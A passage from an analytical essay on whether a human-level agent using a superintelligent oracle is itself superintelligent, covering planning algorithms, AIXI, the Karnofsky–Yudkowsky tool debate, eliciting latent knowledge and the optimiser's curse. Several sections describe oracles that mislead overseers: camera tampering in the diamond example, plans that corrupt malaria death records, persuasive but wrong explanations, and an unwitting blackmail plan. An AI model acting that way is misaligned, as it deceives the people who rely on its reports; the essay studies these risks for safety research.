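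Even with good values, the agent can lack a plan. Ruoss and colleagues found that their program sometimes dithered in positions it was winning easily. When several moves all had the highest possible rating, it picked among them more or less arbitrarily, so it started one winning manoeuvre and then switched to another. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five. Some of these games might end in a draw or even a loss, because small chances of a mistake add up. To prevent this, they had Stockfish pick the move whenever the top five were all rated above 99 per cent.

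The malaria agent could have the same problem. If the oracle rounds its answers, it may give 60 per cent both for starting the programme this month and for starting it next month. The agent could then keep putting off the start while the true figure slowly fell. It should therefore ask a second question to break ties, such as which option would reach the target sooner.

If the available values are poor, an agent can compensate by asking many more questions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network rated 1,658 when it names moves immediately and 3,251 when it guides 100,000 searches per move. (These ratings are on a different scale from those in the table.) The returns diminish quickly, and the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. The program does its 100,000 searches in under five seconds because it runs entirely on one computer. A person asking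 an oracle the same questions by hand, one every ten seconds, would need more than 11 days for a single move.

### Working out values from forecasts

An agent whose oracle answers only forecast questions can still work out values for itself. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a method for doing so. In a Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent collects a reward at each step and wants the largest total, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

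The agent also has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns one possible next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. An oracle could easily do this job. The agent would describe the country and a programme, and ask for one typical example of how the country might look a year later.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For every action available now, ask the simulator for C possible next states.
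2. Do the same from each of those states, and carry on until the tree of possibilities reaches H steps ahead.
3. Give the states at the very end a value of zero, or a rough estimate if one is available.
4. Work backwards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the C states it led to, and the value of a state is the value of the best action in it.
5. Take the action that has the highest value now. When the world has moved on, start again.

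*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) writes the fourth step as a pair of equations, where r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount on later rewards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (V(s₁) + V(s₂) + … + V(s_C)) / C

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the answer to a value question, and the agent has computed it from forecasts alone, even though the tree contains only a tiny fraction of what might happen. The number of calls to the simulator doesn't depend on the number of possible states, so a more complicated country doesn't require more calls. But as Kearns and colleagues acknowledge, the running time grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

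Suppose the malaria agent chooses among three programmes every year and asks for ten sample outcomes of each. Every state then leads to 30 others. Looking two years ahead takes 30 + 30² = 930 calls, or less than a second at one call per millisecond. Looking five years ahead takes about 25 million calls, or seven hours. The agent has to meet its target in ten years, and looking that far ahead takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ calls, or 19,000 years.

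Ten samples may also be too few. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) gives a bound on how far the estimates can be off, which for the agent's first decision is

H² × √((2/C) × ln(2/δ))

where δ controls the chance that the bound fails. With ten samples and a five-year horizon, the bound is more than 9 whatever δ is. If each year's reward lies between 0 and 1, the five-year total can't exceed 5, so this guarantees nothing. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and ten samples might work tolerably well in practice. But the error shrinks only with the square root of C, so halving it takes four times as many samples of every action. Over five years, that multiplies the number of calls by 4⁵, or about a thousand.

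How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on how much it cares about the future. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a formula for this effective horizon, in which R is the largest possible reward per step and ε is the error the agent will tolerate:

H = ln(R / (ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, an agent that values each year half as much as the one before needs to look about five years ahead, while one that discounts by only 10 per cent a year needs to look 44 years ahead. Sparse sampling is therefore practical for impatient agents, but most of the goals that make a superintelligent agent interesting are long-term.

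The survey also describes methods in which the number of questions grows much more slowly with the horizon. But the agent must learn about every state in turn, so the number of questions is also proportional to the number of states. If each of the 50 districts can have either high or low transmission, the country already has 2⁵⁰ states, so these methods don't help the agent.

No algorithm could remove the problem entirely. Kearns and colleagues also prove that any planner that learns about the world only through such a simulator will sometimes need a number of calls that grows exponentially with the horizon. As with the combination lock, an agent might face 50 yes-or-no decisions in a row, where only one of the 2⁵⁰ sequences earns any reward. Each wrong guess rules out only that sequence, so on average the agent has to try half of them. With value questions it would need only 100 answers,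 two for each decision, because the wrong option would always have a value of zero.

Most real problems are unlike this worst case. A malaria programme that is nearly right usually saves nearly as many lives as the best one, and an agent can exploit this. It can also plan more coarsely. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) reduces the number of calls by comparing policies that run for several steps instead of single actions. If the malaria agent commits to each programme for five years at a time, its ten-year plan has only two decisions, and about 900 calls are enough. It can then no longer change course after two or three years, but this may be a small loss if a programme takes a year to set up.

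The agent can also save calls by reusing their results. In *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), many actions share the same sampled future states, so the tree doesn't branch separately for each action. The number of calls then grows only polynomially with the horizon, as long as the shared states remain representative of what the actions would lead to. The paper calls the method "proposal-limited" because the planner wastes most of its effort if the proposed actions are poor or the proposed states are irrelevant. In Armstrong's pair, the human-level agent makes these proposals.

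### AIXI as the limiting case

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, shows what choosing by forecasts would achieve if the number of questions didn't matter. It considers every possible action and every possible outcome, up to some final step m. At step k it chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each x is everything the agent perceives at one step, an observation and a reward r. The last sum is the forecast. It runs over every program q that would have produced exactly these perceptions in response to these actions, and it gives a program of length ℓ(q) the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler explanations of the world count for more. The rest of the formula is for planning. It alternates between averaging over what the agent might perceive and taking the maximum over what it might do, as sparse sampling does with a few samples.

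The agent's part of the calculation is as mechanical as in Armstrong's pair, and the result is, in a precise sense, the best possible agent of its kind. This supports the claim that forecasts and a simple rule are enough in principle. But even with only two possible actions and two possible perceptions at each step, a 50-step plan has 4⁵⁰ possible histories, about 10³⁰. The forecasts are also incomputable, because no program can find every q that fits.

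The formula also supports a reader's correction to Armstrong's 2012 draft, since AIXI maximises the sum of the r's and nothing in the formula refers to malaria. Commenters on the draft explained that this is hard to fix because AIXI's predictions come from arbitrary programs, which can represent the world in any way, so there is no fixed place in them to look up how many people are alive. An oracle that answers questions in ordinary language is more useful here, because the agent can ask it about deaths.

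### The best of the agent's own ideas

A real agent will think of only some of the possible plans, ask the oracle about those, and choose the best. How good that plan is depends on how many plans the agent thinks of, how good they are on average, and how much their quality varies.

We can work this out if we assume that the quality of the agent's ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 100 ideas is then on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Suppose the malaria agent's ideas would lead to an average of 15,000 deaths in year ten, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that the agent needs a minute to write down each idea.

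| Ideas | Best idea, in standard deviations above the mean | Deaths under the best idea | Time to write them all down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 14,200 | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12,500 | under 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 11,100 | 7 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10,100 | nearly 2 years |

Choosing the best of a hundred ideas saves about 2,500 lives a year compared with an average idea, and the agent can come up with a hundred in an afternoon. Each further improvement takes far more ideas. Even a million isn't quite enough to reach the target of 10,000 deaths, because only about one idea in 3.5 million would be that good. The oracle could check a million ideas in 17 minutes, so the agent's own thinking is the slow part. A human-level program on fast hardware would therefore have the advantage.

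Improving the average plan helps far more than generating more plans. If an expert's plans would lead to 13,000 deaths on average, with the same standard deviation as before, about one in 740 would reach the target, and the expert could find one in a day or two. More varied plans help too, because the agent can use the oracle to reject the bad ones with almost no effort. If an agent's plans were no better on average than before but had a standard deviation of 1,500, about one in 2,300 would reach the target. An agent with an oracle should therefore be much more willing to consider strange plans than one that has to rely on its own judgement.

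The bell curve is an assumption. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, as may happen in science, more questions are worth asking. A single agent's ideas also resemble one another, so its 10,000 plans may be 50 plans with small changes, in which case the table overstates the benefit of asking about them all.

It is too pessimistic in another way, because it assumes that the agent learns nothing from the answers. A sensible agent would ask about 100 plans, look at which did well, and base the next 100 on those. If every round improved on the last by 2.5 standard deviations, five rounds, or 500 questions, would bring deaths down to 2,500. The real gains would be much smaller, because most changes to a good plan make it worse, and they would shrink with each round. But even modest progress per round would soon produce a better plan than a single batch of a million questions.

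The agent can also ask about the world before it proposes anything, such as what share of the people who die never reach a clinic, or in which month the test kits usually run out. If it learns that the kits run out just after the rains begin, even an average official might think of changing the import rule. The fourth programme in the malaria example was hard to guess, but fairly easy to find for someone who knew why the other three would disappoint. An agent that only simulates and chooses gains little per question, but Armstrong's agent can use the oracle to understand the problem first. This seems the best answer to the "simulate and choose" objection.

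### The cost of passing every question through an interface

Keeping the agent and the oracle as separate systems creates some extra work. If the oracle keeps no memory between questions, the agent has to explain the situation again every time. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) compares two arrangements. In one, a program consults an oracle that always draws its answer to a given question from the same distribution, so the question must include anything the oracle needs to know about earlier steps. In the other, the program hands the whole task to an oracle that can remember earlier steps and act on its own.

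Suppose the malaria programme produces a monthly report of 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), and the agent consults the oracle every month for ten years. If each question has to include all the reports so far, the agent sends 1,000 tokens in the first month, 2,000 in the second and 120,000 in the last, for a total of 7.26 million. A system that remembers the reports reads each one once, for a total of 120,000. The ratio between the totals is about sixty to one here, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

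To prove that this work can be unavoidable, Wang constructs a task in which the right action at every step depends randomly on the complete history. An agent that leaves out any of the history can only guess. With two possible actions, an agent must do at least 80 per cent of the full work to succeed nine times out of ten.

Reading that grows with the square of the number of months is a nuisance, but a number of plans that multiplies by 30 every year soon makes planning impossible. Few real histories are random in Wang's sense, so a page of summary would usually replace ten years of reports. The advantage of remembering also shrinks if the second system has to do some work to reread what it has stored. If rereading takes a tenth as much work as reading for the first time, the sixtyfold difference in the example falls to about ninefold.

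The interface is a more serious obstacle when an agent needs many quick answers, as the chess program does with its 100,000 searches per move. No person could relay that many questions. The pair can keep up only if the oracle does the searching, which requires the agent to ask for values or plans, or if the agent is itself a program that can ask thousands of questions a second.

Wang points out an advantage of keeping the two apart. If an oracle only answers questions, the agent can usually recover from a bad answer by asking another question, but an oracle that acts can do something irreversible and put the goal out of reach. The malaria agent can ask about a programme that would bankrupt the ministry in its second year and find this out in a millisecond, without harming the ministry.

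## Asking for a plan, and putting the goal into the question

An agent that asks value questions already leaves most of the search to the oracle, and it can hand over the rest by asking a plan question. The malaria agent would write, "What should I do, with my present budget and staff, so that at most 10,000 people die of malaria in year ten?" The oracle would reply with a programme, and the agent would carry it out. The agent then doesn't have to think of programmes itself, so it no longer matters that it never thought of the fourth one.

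### Building a plan from yes-or-no answers

An oracle that answers only yes or no is nearly as useful as one that writes plans. Take the 50 districts again, each of which gets either bed nets or health workers. The agent can proceed as follows:

1. Find out how good a plan can be. Ask whether any plan would achieve G with a probability of at least 50 per cent, then ask about 75 or 25 per cent depending on the answer, and keep halving the gap. Seven questions narrow it to less than one percentage point. Suppose the highest figure that gets a yes is 60 per cent.
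2. Ask whether, with nets in the first district, some choice for the other 49 would still achieve G with a probability of at least 60 per cent.
3. If the answer is yes, put nets in the first district. If it is no, put health workers there, which must work because some plan does.
4. Treat the first district as settled and ask the same question about the second, and so on to the fiftieth.

The whole plan takes 57 questions. No method could do the last three steps with fewer than 50, because 49 yes-or-no answers aren't enough to identify one plan among 2⁵⁰.

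Complexity theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction. The standard example is a logical formula with true-or-false variables. The decision problem is whether any assignment of values makes the formula true, and the search problem is to find such an assignment. Anyone who can solve the decision problem can also solve the search problem by fixing one variable at a time and asking each time whether the formula can still be made true. The same method works for all NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems.

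The question has to be about partial solutions, though. A computer can quickly tell that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors of every such number in a reasonable time. Asking whether the number is prime therefore wouldn't help the searcher find a factor, but it could find one by asking "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" and changing k to narrow the range.

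The agent doesn't need to know which decisions a good plan involves. It can ask whether there is a plan starting with the letter A that would achieve G with a probability of at least 60 per cent if the agent followed it, then work out the rest of the text one character at a time. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each character takes five questions. A plan of 6,000 characters, about two pages, takes 30,000 questions, or half a minute at one per millisecond. Limiting an oracle to one-word answers therefore does little to stop a patient user from getting plans out of it.

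Mistakes are a bigger problem here than with a single forecast, because each answer depends on the ones before. If every answer is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all 50 are right only about 60 per cent of the time. The agent can check the finished plan by asking for a forecast about it. If the forecast is well below 60 per cent, at least one answer was wrong, and the agent can go back and look for it.

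### Asking what a superintelligent agent would do

The agent could also ask, "What would a superintelligent agent with goal G do in my place?" Answering this looks like an ordinary prediction task that requires no planning ability from the oracle.

But a prediction of this kind has to be as good as the plan it predicts. Anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. The oracle might not need to do the same reasoning as the agent it predicts. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues played well without doing Stockfish's search, though it was rated about 400 points below Stockfish. An oracle could probably give a rough answer in the same way, but to answer a hard problem exactly, it might have to go through the superintelligent agent's reasoning step by step.

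Whether the oracle would then contain an agent depends partly on how we define "agent". Bengio and colleagues distinguish between predicting agents and being one, which seems right about the predictor as a whole. The distinction is less reassuring about a detailed simulation inside the predictor, because a process aiming at G still selected the plan, and the official who asked for it is about to follow it.

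The question is also badly posed. A superintelligent agent might draft ten thousand letters overnight, which is useless advice to someone who can write twelve. A world with a superintelligent agent in the health ministry would also differ from ours in other ways. For example, other ministries might have such agents too, and the oracle's answer might depend on these differences. The agent can fix the question by adding "with my abilities and my staff, in the world as it is", but it is then more or less asking for a plan again.

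### What the oracle now has to do

When the agent asks for a plan, it supplies only G and its own ability to act. The oracle has to find the options and forecast their results.

This requires more of the oracle, because an excellent forecaster can be a poor planner. Someone who can always tell whether a given code will open a combination lock still doesn't know the code. If the oracle can't work backward from the goal to a plan, it must search the same 10¹⁵ plans that the agent couldn't, although it may search them faster. An oracle that satisfies Armstrong's definition by accurately forecasting the results of any stated policy might therefore have no good answer when asked for a plan.

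However, the pair only has to do better than the best human to count as superintelligent, so the oracle has to plan better than human experts but doesn't have to find the best possible plan. If "superintelligent oracle" means one that answers all kinds of questions far better than any human, including questions about what to do, it meets this condition by definition. That makes Armstrong's premise about the options much safer, but it also makes his conclusion less surprising, because an oracle that can find a brilliant plan for any G already has most of what a superintelligent agent with goal G would have.

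### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tools that display plans

In May 2012, a year before Armstrong's paper, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that AI developers build systems that only display plans. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. His argument, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in full, starts with Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores them on distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky called such a program a tool.

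Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing in one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results and other actions that would score well. Neither of the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation". He thought that almost all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

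Karnofsky had worked out the idea the year before with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In their published conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched a tool as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn this into a general agent by adding a loop that used the predictor to maximise an explicit goal. Karnofsky thought it probably would, though he wasn't certain, since a program that could only send data might achieve less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money. This is close to Armstrong's claim, but Karnofsky's reservation doesn't apply to Armstrong's pair, which includes someone who can act.

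Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that Karnofsky's sketch left out the hard parts. No program can go through all possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and an AI that invents cures or companies would need a much cleverer search method. His example was the Rubik's Cube. The result of any sequence of turns is easy to calculate, but it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need 20 moves, and about 15 more to show that 20 are always enough. When the search can't be exhaustive, the plan depends on how the search works as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky listed four components that nobody had explained: how the tool understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds a plan, and how it explains the plan to the user. Developers would have to get all four right for a tool, just as for an agent.

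Yudkowsky also thought the explanation was a source of danger. If developers built the tool to choose whichever answer leads to the best outcome by some measure, it might give a false answer when the user's reaction to it would score well. He borrowed an example from a forum user in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

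Karnofsky has turned out to be closer to right about explanation. Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to build a system that could explain its plans in ordinary language, and chatbots now do this routinely. Yudkowsky's point about search still stands. He returned to it in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who suggested a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was conceivable and might be somewhat safer. But a user could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical, and its plans would then be as dangerous as an agent's.

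*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, makes the same argument about asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth thinks "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans", because almost all plans fail, and only a tiny share of those that succeed are acceptable to people. Whether the best plans tend to involve gaining power is a separate question. Ngo objected in the comments that the same argument could be made about winning a chess game, where it is plainly wrong. Programs find superb chess plans without being dangerous, so Wentworth would have to explain what makes curing cancer different. This seems a fair objection to the claim about danger. It also suggests that planning for some goals demands much more of an oracle than planning for others.

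The two sides agree more than they seem to about whether the pair is superintelligent. If a tool and an agent differ only in their last instruction, a person who carries out the tool's plan supplies the missing instruction. Karnofsky's hope for safety was that the person might decline to carry out the plan. To decline for the right reasons, the person has to be able to tell from the plan whether it would achieve what they want.

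### Stating G and recognising it

An oracle can answer forecast questions without being told the agent's goal, G. It predicts deaths, costs and strikes, and the agent evaluates those predictions. To ask for a plan, the agent has to put G into words, and the oracle will find a plan that fits the wording.

Even a goal that looks as precise as "at most 10,000 people die of malaria in year ten" could be satisfied by a plan that drives a million people out of the worst districts and across the border, or one that leaves more people to die of something else first. *Tools versus agents* gives a more extreme example, in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The strength of Karnofsky's proposal is that anyone who saw both plans on a screen would refuse the first.

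Most bad plans would be harder to spot. A commenter on the conversation with Wentworth imagines asking an oracle how to beat a chess grandmaster. The oracle's advice is to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster concludes that his opponent knows about an affair and will reveal it, so he loses on purpose. The opponent has blackmailed him without knowing it, because the plan looked like small talk.

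The agent can ask for a preview of the results, but the preview has to be short and can't describe the whole future. *Superintelligence 15* points out that the AI has to choose what to include, so it needs some idea of what the user might object to. The preview is unnecessary if the AI understands the user's values completely, and if it misunderstands them without realising it, the preview will leave out the detail that would have changed the user's mind. Previews help most when the AI knows which features might matter but isn't sure how the user feels about them.

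An agent with an oracle can still ask follow-up questions. It can ask which result of the plan it would be most upset to learn about, how many people would leave the country, or why the grandmaster would care about Madrid. A few questions like these would expose every bad plan described so far, but only if the oracle's answers reflect what it has actually worked out about the plan, which is surprisingly hard to ensure.

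### The diamond and the camera

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this difficulty in a 2021 report and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In their main example, an AI runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Developers have trained a predictor to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. One sequence puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so the footage looks perfect even though a thief then takes the real diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor probably had to represent the screen and the theft somewhere in its calculations, so it probably contains the information that the diamond is gone.

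Training the predictor to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" may not solve the problem. The developers can correct its answers in many cases where they know the truth, but at least two rules would give the right answer in all those cases. The predictor could report what its own model of the vault implies about the diamond, or what a person watching the footage would believe. The two rules differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the developers can't supply the right answers for those cases because the footage would fool them too. Nothing in the training favours the first rule, and the second may well be easier to learn.

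The malaria agent has the same problem if the oracle learned what a successful programme is from cases that officials judged to be successes. When asked for a plan under which few people die, the oracle may look for one under which officials would believe that few people had died. This would hardly matter if it were comparing three ordinary programmes, but a search through billions of plans will find some that mislead officials and will rank them highly, because corrupting the records is often easier than curing the sick. Follow-up questions wouldn't help, since the oracle would answer them by the same rule.

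Armstrong avoids the difficulty by defining his oracle as accurate. If the definition holds, the oracle's answer will be that the diamond is gone. That leaves open whether anyone could build such an oracle and know that they had.

Bengio's predictor is one attempt to do so. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a way to prepare its training data. Developers enter statements they are sure of, such as proven theorems, as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody made a claim. A guard's note that the diamond is safe becomes "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe". The predictor has to explain why the guard wrote this, and it must always consider the explanation that the diamond is safe. It therefore learns to assign a probability to the diamond being safe as well as to the guard writing that it is, and a user can ask about either.

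Bengio argued that such a predictor would err mostly on the side of caution. In his simplified version, it learns from statements that are certainly true or certainly false, then sorts statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, its worst mistake would be to answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, so people could trust its confident answers. Few statements about the future are certain, so he suggested that users ask about probabilities instead. "The clinics will run out of test kits" is uncertain, but "the probability that the clinics will run out is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, given the evidence.

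Bengio didn't claim to have solved ELK. He thought a predictor that sometimes leaves out information it has learned is good enough for safety, because people can decline to act whenever its answer is uncertain. It would be less satisfactory for an agent that wants to achieve G, because the agent would lose every good plan that the oracle couldn't confirm, probably including the most original ones. When an audience member asked what might go wrong, Bengio said he couldn't rule out that the meaning of the predictor's statements would gradually drift from what people mean by them. He added that developers could test for this.

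The fuller version that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 adds a check on reasoning. For difficult questions, the predictor must output the intermediate claims behind its answer, give each a probability, and combine them into the answer. The training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. So if the answer "the diamond is safe" depended on ignoring a screen, either the screen would appear among the claims or the probabilities would be inconsistent with the answer. They admit that this covers only what the predictor can put into words, and that its network could in principle hold beliefs that appear in none of its statements. Their argument for accuracy applies in the limit of large amounts of data and computation, and they give requirements for preparing the data but no finished algorithm. The work of 2025 and 2026 offers a reasoned design, but does not yet include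 an experiment on a predictor that could detect camera tampering when its developers could not.

### The optimiser's curse

Even an oracle that hides nothing will make some errors, and choosing the plan it scores highest favours plans that it overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth exactly 0, and the oracle scores each one with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 1. The plan with the largest error in its favour will get the highest score, which will be about 3.2 on average, even though that plan is worth 0 like the others. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

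Usually the plans do differ, and then choosing among them still helps, though less than it appears to. Suppose the malaria agent's plans would lead to 15,000 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the oracle's forecasts have random errors, also with a standard deviation of 1,000.

| Plans compared | Forecast deaths under the winner | Actual deaths under the winner |
|---|---|---|
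| 10 | 12,800 | 13,900 |
| 1,000 | 10,400 | 12,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,100 | 11,600 |

As the agent compares more plans, its results improve but fall further short of what it expected. With a million plans, it expects to beat its target of 10,000 easily, but it misses. Asking for a plan hides this effect, because the agent sees only one plan and doesn't know how many the oracle rejected. If the oracle scored all 2⁵⁰ plans for the districts, and the errors were independent, the largest error would be about eight standard deviations.

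The agent can correct for this by moving each forecast towards the average, and moving the less reliable forecasts further. In the table, half of the variation in the forecasts is error, so the agent should move each forecast halfway towards the average of 15,000. The winner among 1,000 plans then has a forecast of 12,700, which is correct. The correction can change the order of the plans only if some forecasts are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar programme has a forecast of 12,000 deaths with a standard error of 500, and a strange one has a forecast of 11,000 with a standard error of 2,000. The corrected forecasts are 12,600 and 14,200, so the familiar programme is better. An agent with an oracle can safely consider strange plans only if the oracle is nearly as reliable about them as about ordinary ones.

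A perfectly calibrated oracle's estimates would already include this correction. If each estimate is the right average given everything the oracle knows, the plan with the highest estimate will do as well on average as predicted, however many plans were compared. Bengio's predictor is meant to produce such estimates. But any real network would only approximate them, so a wide search would still favour plans the network overrates.

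The agent needs to distinguish errors in the forecast from errors in how it stated G. If the forecast is wrong, the agent finds out in year ten, when 12,700 people have died instead of the 10,400 the oracle predicted. A more accurate oracle would have avoided the mistake. If the agent stated G badly, everything happens as predicted, but the result isn't what the agent wanted. Greater accuracy doesn't help with this, and a more thorough search makes it worse. Suppose one plan in a million gets recorded deaths below 10,000 by disrupting the records, and one in a billion does so by curing people. An agent that compares a hundred plans will probably find neither and settle for something sensible. An oracle that searches every plan finds a thousand that disrupt the records for each one that cures people, and if the question mentioned only recorded deaths, it has no reason to prefer the cure.

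### Carrying out the plan

Even if the oracle finds an excellent plan for the right goal, the agent still has to execute it with human-level understanding, skill and speed.

The agent couldn't understand some of the oracle's plans. Yudkowsky's example was an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer. If the user asks why, no human can check the answer. Similarly, the full reason for a chess computer's move may be a tree of billions of positions. The agent can still act on the advice, since anyone can send a DNA sequence to a laboratory or push a pawn. But if it doesn't know why a plan works, it can't tell which changes are harmless. If the laboratory offers a slightly different sequence at half the price, the agent has to ask the oracle again.

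The agent would often have to go back to the oracle anyway, because a complete plan would be impractically large. A complete plan for a 40-move chess game, with a reply to each of the 30 or so moves the opponent could make each turn, would have about 10⁵⁹ branches. The commenter who imagined the trip to Madrid suggested a smaller plan, which is to make one move, look at the board, and ask for another plan. The malaria agent could do the same each month, and would need to understand only that month's instructions.

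Other plans, like those that depend on a live negotiation, call for skill or speed that the agent lacks and can't always hire.

The agent can include its own limits in the question and ask for the best plan that an ordinary person could follow. The oracle can then leave out anything that depends on brilliance. This restriction can't raise the best available chance of success and will often lower it, so its usefulness depends on how many excellent plans are easy to carry out. Quite a few are. Children with severe diarrhoea often died of dehydration until researchers worked out that a solution of sugar and salts in the right proportions lets the gut absorb water. The discovery took years of physiology, but a parent can mix the drink in a minute. When the difficulty lies in knowing what to do, an ordinary agent with a superintelligent oracle could do as well as almost anyone. This doesn't apply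 to playing the violin, where the difficulty lies in playing the notes well rather than knowing which ones to play.

Yudkowsky warned that asking for plans people can understand creates a new problem. If the oracle picks plans by whether users feel they understand them, it will favour persuasive explanations over correct ones. The agent can reduce this risk by asking for plans that it would follow correctly. Whether its staff would carry out each step correctly is a factual question that the oracle can forecast. The agent can also test its own understanding by guessing what would happen if it changed one step and comparing the guess with the oracle's forecast. Both methods require the oracle to predict what the agent will do after reading the answer.

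## Can the oracle predict the results of the agent's own choices?

The malaria agent asks the oracle about the results of its own choices, which depend on what the oracle tells it. By contrast, forecasting next week's rain doesn't affect the rain. Armstrong's argument depends on the oracle giving a true answer to "What happens if I do this?", and this can fail in several ways. The oracle may answer a slightly different question about the same action. The result may depend on later choices that the agent hasn't made yet. The answer itself may also change what happens.

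### Actions observed and actions imposed

Suppose half of all years bring a severe malaria season and half a mild one, and spraying houses saves lives in both kinds of season. Reports of standing water tend to reach the ministry before a severe season, so past managers sprayed in 80 per cent of severe years and 20 per cent of mild ones.

| | Deaths in a severe season | Deaths in a mild season |
|---|---|---|
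| Spraying | 24,000 | 10,000 |
| No spraying | 30,000 | 14,000 |

If an observer learns only that the manager is spraying this year, the season is probably severe, and the expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 24,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 21,200. In a year without spraying, it is 0.2 × 30,000 + 0.8 × 14,000 = 17,200. An agent that compared these figures would decide not to spray. But if someone imposes the choice regardless of the reports, the season is as likely to be severe as it was before the choice. The expected number of deaths is then 17,000 with spraying and 22,000 without, so the agent should spray.

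Statisticians call this confounding. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two probabilities of an outcome e after an action a as follows, where s is a hidden state of the world, such as the coming season:

Observed: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

Imposed: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The two formulas differ only in the last term, because the action is evidence about the hidden state in the first but not in the second. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gets the imposed version by writing an equation for everything in the situation, then replacing the equation that determines the action with a fixed value. In the malaria example, this removes the link between the reports and the spraying.

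According to causal decision theory, the agent should ask about imposed actions, because only the effects of a choice matter. According to evidential decision theory, it should ask what is likely given that it takes the action, and choose the action that would be the best news. An evidential agent can still choose to spray the houses. If it has read the reports and includes them in its question, its choice gives the oracle no further information about the season, so the two questions have the same answer. The answers differ only if the choice is evidence of something the agent can't find out and report.

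The standard case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that takes one box can expect $990,000 and an agent that takes both can expect $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way. With these sums, the two theories disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one.

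Oracles would make such situations more common. A manufacturer with its own oracle could ask whether the malaria agent would pay a high price for nets, and set the price accordingly before they met. The agent's willingness to refuse a high price would then be evidence that the manufacturer had set a low one, even though the refusal itself did not cause the low price.

The oracle can still be accurate, since both questions usually have definite answers. Armstrong's argument can use whichever question the correct decision theory recommends. But the agent has to ask the right one, and the oracle needs a causal model to predict the results of imposed actions. A longer record of when past managers sprayed and how many people died wouldn't supply one. The oracle also can't answer the observed version for actions that the agent is certain not to take. If it assigns a probability of zero to the agent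 closing every clinic, it can't calculate what is likely given that the agent does so. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring every action to have a nonzero probability.

### Later choices and later answers

Suppose the agent asks how many people will die in year ten if it hires health workers now. The answer depends on what the agent does in the following nine years, and it will consult the oracle about those decisions too. So the oracle has to predict its own future answers and how the agent will react to them.

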